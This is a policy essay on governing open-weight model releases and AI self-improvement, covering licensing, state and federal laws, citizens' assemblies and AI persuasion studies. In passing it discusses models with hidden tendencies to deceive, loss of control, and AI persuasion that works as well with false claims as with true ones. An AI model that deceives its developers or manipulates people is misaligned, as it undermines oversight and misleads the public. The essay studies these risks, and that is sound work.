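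NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options: restrict the publication of powerful models' weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or accept or promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) explains that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The agency wanted the government to set risk thresholds, measure how far open models trailed closed ones, and keep the option of restricting access later. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear too late, after a developer had already released the dangerous model.

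NTIA says it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its meetings with experts, but Aaronson disputes that it listened. She found no account of the comments in the final report, and NTIA cancelled a discussion with her about the process. The only acknowledgement she found was in a speech, where the agency's head said it had learned to focus on marginal risk. The recommendation matched what most commenters wanted, but without a published reply nobody can tell whether the comments influenced it. NTIA had no legal duty to reply because it was writing advice rather than a binding rule.

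The advice didn't bind anyone either. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. Some of the monitoring NTIA had in mind now happens. British and American institutes, for example, tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. But the American government had no power to make Moonshot wait for the results.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

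Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population. Members hear from experts, discuss the subject over several days and write recommendations. A deliberative poll also uses a representative sample, but measures participants' opinions before and after the discussion, often comparing them with those of a control group that doesn't take part. Both methods show what people think once they have learned about a subject, which an ordinary poll can't do.

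Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta in December 2022, one of the largest of its kind. Meta chose the subject, bullying and harassment. Nearly 6,000 social media users from 32 countries spent a weekend considering 56 proposals, with arguments for and against each. They discussed the proposals in small groups and agreed on questions for competing experts. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating, so the lab could separate the effect of the discussion from other changes in opinion.

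Anthropic tried a more direct approach in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to take part in technology decisions. In their Collective Constitutional AI experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a "constitution", the rules Anthropic uses to train Claude. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's version and another on a version its own researchers wrote. As Aaronson recounts, the organisers found the public's model less biased and just as capable at core tasks. But the participants decided only how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic still decided whether to release it and what to build next.

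The Collective Intelligence Project also organised assemblies with OpenAI. Many participants worried more about losing skills and autonomy than about AI safety, so citizens may not share the priorities of the researchers who want to consult them.

Independent organisers have worked with smaller groups. In 2023, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University convened 40 Americans online to discuss AI in government records, health records, browsing histories and facial recognition. During its EU presidency in 2024, the Belgian Federal Government held a panel whose members were chosen by lot and met over three weekends. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) published these with a survey of 734 residents. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* highlights their concerns about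 cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

None of Meta's forum, Anthropic's experiment or Zhang's assembly was about open release or self-improvement, and the Swiss concerns are mostly about how people use AI. These projects are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but they don't show what an informed public would decide about publishing weights or automating research.

In 2026, the main demand was for more citizens' assemblies. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event for 99 participants that spring, which ended with a call for a full citizens' assembly. An Irish parliamentary committee had already recommended one, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the call in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should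 establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Ireland is a promising place to try this because it has linked citizens' assemblies to binding votes before. One assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and the government put the question to a referendum in 2018. Without such a link, a government or company can ignore an assembly's recommendations.

### Elections and ballot measures

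Elections give citizens more power because the winners can pass laws that companies must obey. But a voter must choose one candidate for every issue, and AI is seldom among the issues voters care about most. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, the journalist Ashley Gold (2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had run for Congress in New York. Voters of both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. But AI came last when they ranked 13 issues by how much they cared about each.

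Voters may also struggle to find a party that represents their view. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent the Republicans, but 39 percent trusted neither. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A politician could safely ignore even a large majority if few of its members would change their vote over the issue. Organised opposition can matter more than majority opinion, and Bores lost his race after the AI industry made him a prominent target.

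Ballot measures avoid this problem by putting a single proposal to the voters. In Switzerland and about half of US states, citizens can force a vote by collecting enough signatures. The result can be binding, but voters can only accept or reject the campaigners' text, and they often read nothing about it beyond official pamphlets and paid advertising. A measure that fixed a technical threshold could soon be out of date, and in California the legislature usually can't change a voter-approved law without another public vote. It would be safer for voters to decide only the principle, such as requiring a permit for dangerous releases.

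### Secrets, deadlines and who asks the question

Citizens can't judge evidence they aren't allowed to see, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's study. A panel could hear such evidence in private, as juries sometimes do, but it couldn't then fully explain its decision to everyone else. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for decisions about self-improvement than for those about open release, where outsiders can often test the model itself.

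Deliberation is also slow. NTIA's consultation took about nine months from Biden's order to the final report, and Ireland's abortion referendum came more than a year and a half after its assembly first met. No assembly could have met, learned about Kimi K3 and reached a decision in the 11 days before Moonshot published its weights. Citizens could decide beforehand how much risk they would accept and who should have to prove a model is safe. Officials could then apply those principles to each release. Automated research has no launch date, so a panel would also have to decide what should trigger a review.

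The organiser's choice of question can matter as much as the answer. A company that asks how its chatbot should behave has already decided that there will be a chatbot. A campaign group can slant the question the other way by asking only about dangers. An independent committee could reduce this slant by choosing the experts and checking the briefing material. The Belgian panel had an oversight committee. Panel members should also be able to change the question or reject every option offered.

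Even a perfectly run national panel would represent only one country. The survey behind the superintelligence statement, for example, covered only American adults. Meta's forum shows that organisers can recruit people from dozens of countries, and The Living Library lists other options, including a series of linked discussions around the world. But there is no world government to carry out a global panel's recommendations, so states would still have to agree to adopt them.

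### AI's power to persuade

AI can also influence the people who are supposed to decide about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

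Of those who initially disagreed with the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment with real money, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was giving false information.

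Five to ten months later, the shift from talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation long before an election may matter little, although repeated conversations could matter more. A citizens' panel is more vulnerable to short-lived effects because its members vote within days of hearing the arguments. But they also hear one another's objections, whereas the participants in these experiments talked to one persuader at a time.

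Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That is a particular problem when the public is deciding how to regulate those developers. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 percent of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. An assembly's organisers have more control over their members' sources than an election authority has over voters' sources. They could check the claims in any AI-written material, limit the length and speed of an AI system's replies, and have people with opposing views answer members' questions.

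## National licences for releasing models

Under a licensing law, AI companies would need approval for powerful models, much as aircraft makers and drug companies do for their products. Licensing suits closed models fairly well, because the authority can withdraw a licence and the company can then switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the authority's only real chance to decide is before publication.

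### One model's way through a licence

Suppose an American company has trained an open-weight model called Heron and wants to publish the weights on 1 June. Most serious proposals would put the model through a process like the following.

The authority first has to establish whether Heron needs a licence at all. Many proposals go by the number of calculations in the training run, because a company can estimate it in advance. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's active parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training, and then by six. If Heron has 100 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, the result is:

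6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below California's of 10²⁶. The count is also a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model trained on a stronger one's outputs might be better at hacking than Heron and still need no licence. A threshold based on measured ability would cover that model, but somebody would have to test every plausible model to find out which ones need a licence.

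The company then applies for a licence. For a closed model, much of the application would describe its safeguards. Heron's users can remove its safeguards, so the company has to test the most dangerous version it could make, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and submit the results. It also has to give the testers the weights so they can try to make a more dangerous one.

A government agency could do the testing, or it could authorise private firms to do it. An agency answers to the public but may struggle to hire enough specialists. Private firms can pay more, but if developers choose and pay their own testers, the most lenient firm will get the most business. The agency could avoid this by assigning a firm to each developer and collecting the fee itself.

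If the testers conclude that an altered Heron has a 10 percent chance of enabling a catastrophic attack, the outcome depends on the standard of proof. Heron passes if the agency must show that the model is probably dangerous, but fails if the company must show with 95 percent confidence that it isn't.

The right standard depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, B the benefit lost by withholding a safe one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Refusing is better on average when:

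p > B ÷ (B + H)

A 5 percent limit therefore implies that a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and a 50 percent limit implies that they are equally bad. H is smaller for a closed model because the company can end the service when harm appears, so the agency could reasonably approve a closed model and refuse an open one with the same abilities.

Legislators also have to settle what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through by accident, but if it counts as refusal, officials can block a model without giving a reason.

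If the company appeals a refusal, a judge could let a closed model run during the case and stop it later if the agency won. Heron's open release could not be undone, so the refusal has to stay in force until the court decides. That delay hurts the company, which is a good argument for strict deadlines on the court as well as the agency.

The scheme is weakest after the agency approves a model. Suppose Heron comes out on 1 June, and in September researchers find a cheap way to make it much better at designing pathogens. The agency withdraws the licence. The company and hosting sites in the same country take down the files, but existing copies keep working. Khawam (2026) starts from the same loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and looks for other points where export rules could still work.

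By September, people will also have published many modified versions of Heron. Requiring a licence for each one will overwhelm the agency with applications from hobbyists, but exempting them all will allow unlicensed versions that may be more dangerous than the one the agency tested.

The agency could reduce the problem by deciding in two stages. It would first license Heron as a hosted service, which it could still stop, and decide some months later, with evidence from real use, whether the weights could be released. Some weaknesses would still appear only once people had the weights.

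### From a 2023 proposal to Amodei's

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the case in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group, which included researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that abilities spread quickly once somebody has published or copied a model.

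Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a register to show regulators what developers were doing, and some way to enforce the standards. The standards would include a risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, and continued monitoring afterwards. Licensing was the strongest form of enforcement they considered, but they treated it more as an option to develop than as a finished scheme, partly because it could protect established companies.

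Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed a licensing body in a framework they published that September. Lawmakers then turned mostly to disclosure. Amodei explains that Anthropic supported this approach at the time because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. In June 2026 he judged that Mythos Preview's hacking ability had settled the matter and that it was time for binding rules.

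He based his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation inspected by the government. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. He accepted that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

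Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release or reverse it. It could realistically reverse the release of Claude, but it could not reverse the release of Heron. The comparison with aviation also fails for Heron, because an aviation authority can ground a type of aircraft after a crash.

Amodei's November outline goes further and would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial launches, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In June he had wanted to limit the blocking power to four named risks to prevent political abuse, but the outline also covers "other key national security risks". An official who wanted to punish a company could use that broad category to justify blocking its models.

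Amodei describes a power to block, which isn't quite the same as a licence. An aircraft may not carry passengers until the authority has certified it, so a delayed decision keeps it out of service. If a company may release its model unless the government objects, it can go ahead while officials are still deciding. A law for open weights would have to make the company wait for an answer.

### The laws already in force

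The EU AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models but doesn't make them ask for permission. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will.

A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free licence is exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, including technical documentation for the authorities. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. Heron, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, would normally have the same safety duties as a closed model of its size.

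Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. The table lists their terms alongside the EU's. The dates and deadlines for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the audit rule for Illinois comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Start | Main duties on the largest developers | Power over a release |
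|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
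| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |

None of the three state laws requires a licence, so no official has to approve a model before it is released. The laws require companies to disclose what they do, and Illinois makes them pay someone to check. Under SB 53, California can also fine a company for breaking its own published framework. But the company writes that framework, and could release a model that its tests had found dangerous if the framework allowed it.

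The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Even the original bill would have let the developer judge the risk first and the state sue afterwards, which is of little use once the model's weights have been released.

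The lawmakers behind these acts, the strongest state AI safety laws in the country, don't think they are enough. In September 2026, just after passing them, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) used *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* to ask the companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

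The Commission's powers come closest to a licensing authority's, but it normally uses them on models that are already on the market. It can test a model, ask for changes and finally demand a recall. A recall would come too late for an open model like Kimi. The Commission could do more by using the notice it receives during training to start discussions before publication, but the Act gives it no general right to make the developer wait.

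China comes closer to licensing AI services. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI products to the Chinese public. The assessment deals mostly with forbidden content, including political content. The rules apply to services offered to people in China, so they aren't a safety test for model weights that anyone abroad can download.

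### The unpublished American review

The United States has an officially voluntary federal review of frontier models, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. Under his order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

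White House officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *Baffling* (2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that nobody else knew the thresholds or which partners would get early access to the models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in October.

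Outsiders know about the review mostly from people the White House briefed. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, with no clear definition of the last two. During the review, the model would stay at a high-security site, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would take part, so it may be hard to tell who is responsible for a decision.

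Open-weight models made by American companies are reportedly exempt from the US review of frontier models, as *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also found. The framework specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Chinese open-weight models escape the review because it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and one source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials said they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

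The exemption has a precedent in an earlier export rule, which let developers publish model weights without a licence. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the benefits "currently outweigh the risks". That may have been right in January 2025, but as a permanent principle it gets the priorities backwards, because the government now examines models that a company can withdraw and exempts models that nobody can withdraw. The EU also exempts open models, but only below the level at which it expects serious risk.

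Whether the review is really voluntary is in dispute. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies might come to treat it as an obligation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that they already do. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the wider launch on 8 July.

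These two cases are persuasive evidence that the government can delay the release of a closed American model when it wants to. They happened in a single summer and don't establish a settled system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. But a company that has just seen the public lose access to a rival's best models is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects that officials can do so without published standards or a clear route to court, and that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested.

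The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives and Trump signed on 29 September, is weaker still. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes it as a "morally binding" commitment. It encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their models, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said would be the company's own board. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned consequences for companies that broke the agreement but didn't specify any.

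Görgen criticises the Accord, while Amodei is more positive about it because it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Both views can be right. Audits may improve a company's habits, and a board that receives a bad report will find it harder to claim ignorance. But no public authority receives the report or can stop a release because of it, so the Accord does not change who may publish a dangerous model.

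### Federal bills after the election

Several members of Congress want a stronger role for the government but disagree about how strong. The proposal nearest to a licence is a draft by Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat). According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still negotiating how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

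The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives is more detailed but less forceful. Its duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and they increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would apply the state laws' approach nationally.

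The Senate draft would override those state laws, and the FRONTIER Act would affect them by setting uniform national standards. A June draft by two of the FRONTIER Act's backers, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Limiting state laws would probably be justified if the federal government gained the power to block dangerous models, but not if it only adopted the duties California already imposes, since the states would lose the freedom to go further.

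Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced another bill, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Applying this duty literally to published weights would implicitly ban open release, but exempting them would leave out the models that are hardest to stop.

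Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced. At the end of November, Stanton described federal legislation as largely stalled. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told him that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate on safety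 after seeing "the consequences of their inaction". The Senate draft gives her view some support, because two of its three negotiators are senior Republicans. It is less clear whether they will still want to negotiate once they are in the minority.

### Free speech and permission to publish

In the United States, the main obstacle to licensing has little to do with party politics: the First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that block publication before a court has found the material unlawful. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is close to a textbook prior restraint. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

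The best-known precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and needed the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused to let him share either the source code or his academic paper. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a district court held that both were speech and that restricting them was unconstitutional. The government later relaxed its encryption rules, so the Supreme Court never settled the question.

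Programmers read and write source code, but nobody can read billions of model weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* therefore argues that a limit on transmitting weights regulates what the weights do, since they generally express nothing. Courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

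Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. A restriction would then have to survive strict scrutiny, meaning that the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow way of acting on it. Preventing a biological attack is surely a compelling reason, but the government would have difficulty proving that the model in question made an attack more likely and that nothing short of a ban would be enough.

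In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they still class limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. The argument that weights express nothing seems stronger, because a person who downloads Heron wants a working model and has no message to read in its weights. A developer's papers and code are different, so a careful law would cover only the weight files and leave the developer free to publish everything it has written about them. The State Department did not leave Bernstein that freedom.

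*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licence, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described suitable protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had a short fixed period in which to allow a film or go to court, where the censor had to prove that the film was not protected speech. The court had to rule promptly.

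Putting the burden of proof on the government, as these protections do, conflicts only partly with the caution that irreversible releases call for, because a law can still set a modest threshold for what the agency must prove. For Heron, the agency would have to show that the chance of enabling a catastrophe was above 5 percent, not that a catastrophe was likely. Its testers' estimate of 10 percent would support that finding, but a judge might still consider such an estimate too speculative, and a real case would probably be decided on this question.

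The grounds for refusal also need to exclude a model's opinions. The Center for American Progress notes that Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and fears that officials could secretly make release conditional on changes to what a model says. It wants public disclosure of any restriction, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president. Published reasons would help most, because a developer can't challenge a condition in court, or complain about it usefully, if the government never has to write it down.

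### Safe harbours

Instead of forbidding careless releases, governments could also offer a liability safe harbour, which would protect a developer from certain lawsuits if it had met conditions set in advance. For open weights, these might include independent tests of an altered version of the model and a period as a hosted service before the weights are released. If someone else later misused a copy, the developer could cite its compliance in its defence. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a similar defence for AI developers in general if they obtained a certificate from a state-approved private body.

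This is attractive to developers of open models, who can't limit their exposure by cutting off a dangerous user. It also avoids most of the free-speech problem, because nobody needs permission to publish.

How strongly a safe harbour encourages testing depends on how much liability the developer would face without it. If a company has a 2 percent chance of losing a $5 billion lawsuit, protection is worth about $100 million, enough to pay for a lot of testing. If courts would blame only the attacker, protection is worth almost nothing and the company has little reason to test. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth for altered copies of open models. A safe harbour would also leave victims without compensation from the developer unless the law required the developer to carry insurance or pay into a fund.

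The conservative Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* uses the same term for a different bargain. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. The company would gain no protection from lawsuits over harm.

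The plan's main purpose is to give developers an American alternative to Chinese open models, and it might well do that. It would also get more open models tested before release. But Moonshot could ignore the bargain, and so could any company that doesn't need to cooperate with its rivals. If Heron failed its evaluation and its maker had never claimed the protection, the maker could publish it the next day.

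## Rules on self-improvement inside companies

Companies use AI to develop AI every day, mostly for ordinary work that few people want to ban. A law on self-improvement therefore has to specify the step at which a company must stop and ask for permission.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, finds broad agreement that the risk from AI self-improvement is serious but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. It expects self-improvement to arrive gradually, through better models, better tools and better ways of making AI systems work together (*Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*). The institute set up an initiative on these risks in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute and an $875,000 grant (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)*, 2026).

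In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the initiative's December analysis, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can do different jobs. A model that suggests code to an engineer is less worrying than an identical copy that picks the experiments, controls the computers and grades its own results.

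### Four places to draw the line

Where best to draw a line depends partly on which danger it is meant to prevent. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes several differing official descriptions of the danger. Google DeepMind worries about misuse of models that speed up AI progress, which could let someone obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. The British and American AI safety institutes list the rapid pace of progress and agents that help people build AI designed to cause harm. A speed limit would address the pace but do little about theft of the research software.

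The table compares four candidate lines.

| Line | What a rule might require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | A licence once AI leads half of the work | The share depends on what one counts |
| Speed of progress | A halt once progress reaches several times its earlier pace | The company finds out afterwards, and the cause may be unclear |
| Absence of human approval | A person's consent to every important change | People can approve things they don't understand |
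| A model training its successor | A permit before AI runs a frontier-scale training run | Much of the improvement happens before the run |

If companies needed a licence once AI did a set share of their AI development, the result would depend on how that share was measured. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosures that AI writes more than 80 percent of the company's merged code but leads only 26 percent of its AI research and development. If the law required a licence at 50 percent, Anthropic would need one by the first measure but not by the second. It could also lower the second figure by naming a person as leader of each project.

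Speed is closer to what people fear, because checking a model takes time. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes self-improvement one of three kinds of capability the company tracks. One way for AI to reach the highest threshold, "Critical", is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But three months at five times the 2024 pace is 15 months of progress, all made before the threshold was reached. The framework also has an earlier trigger, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, although deciding when an agent has done so is a matter of judgement.

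A speed limit also needs a baseline and a reliable measurement. METR's plausible range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so if the legal limit had been twice that pace, the company and the regulator would have argued from the same data about whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed the best-known version of the third line, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The principle is easy to understand and would forbid the most extreme form of self-improvement. It would change little now, since people still direct the research at the leading companies. It also doesn't define what counts as approval. An engineer who accepts hundreds of AI-written changes a day has approved each of them in some sense, but probably couldn't explain what they do together.

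The fourth line is more concrete, but a rule would have to specify the size of the model. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments. Requiring a permit for every small experiment would be unworkable. Frontier-scale runs are easier to regulate because a company starts few of them, and each takes months and a great deal of computing power.

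A Chinese commentary combines several of these lines. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) sets out five levels:

- Ordinary research assistance would need no extra restrictions.
- Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs.
- Systems that propose their own hypotheses or alter their own structure would have limited resources and compulsory outside tests.
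- Systems that do most of the development would need a special licence and continuous audits.
- Full self-improvement without supervision would be banned in principle, and any experiments would need an international evaluation.

The commentary also recommends breaking up the loop, so that the system that proposes a change doesn't also carry it out and judge the result. This is probably its most useful idea, because an inspector can check who did each job without measuring how fast AI is progressing. The difficult boundary is between the third and fourth levels, because applying the phrase "most of the development" again requires counting shares.

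The start of a frontier-scale training run seems the best point to require a permit, since it has a date and an inspector inside the company could hardly miss it. Shares and speeds would work better as warnings that prompt a closer look. No theory yet supplies the numbers for a threshold, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, so for now any threshold will be a judgement call.

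### A wait before each new model can help

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a regulation that would bar a company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model from using it to improve future frontier models for a set period. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, including Amodei's description of full self-improvement as "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company".

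The wait gives people time to examine a model before it can affect the next one. If a new model has a hidden tendency to deceive, for example, researchers could find it before the model writes code for its successor's training. The rule also means nobody has to decide how much of the research AI is doing.

Such a rule still needs careful drafting. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum writer annawang (2026) describes a similar rule that would block nearly all internal use, not just capability research. During training, a developer saves successive versions of a model, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint it wanted to use, the developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short code computed from the exact weights. The waiting period would start that day. The auditor wouldn't need the weights, and the developer couldn't later substitute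 a different version without changing the hash.

A company might try to avoid the wait by improving its model in many steps, each too small to count as significant. To prevent this, annawang would compare every checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. An auditor could release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it.

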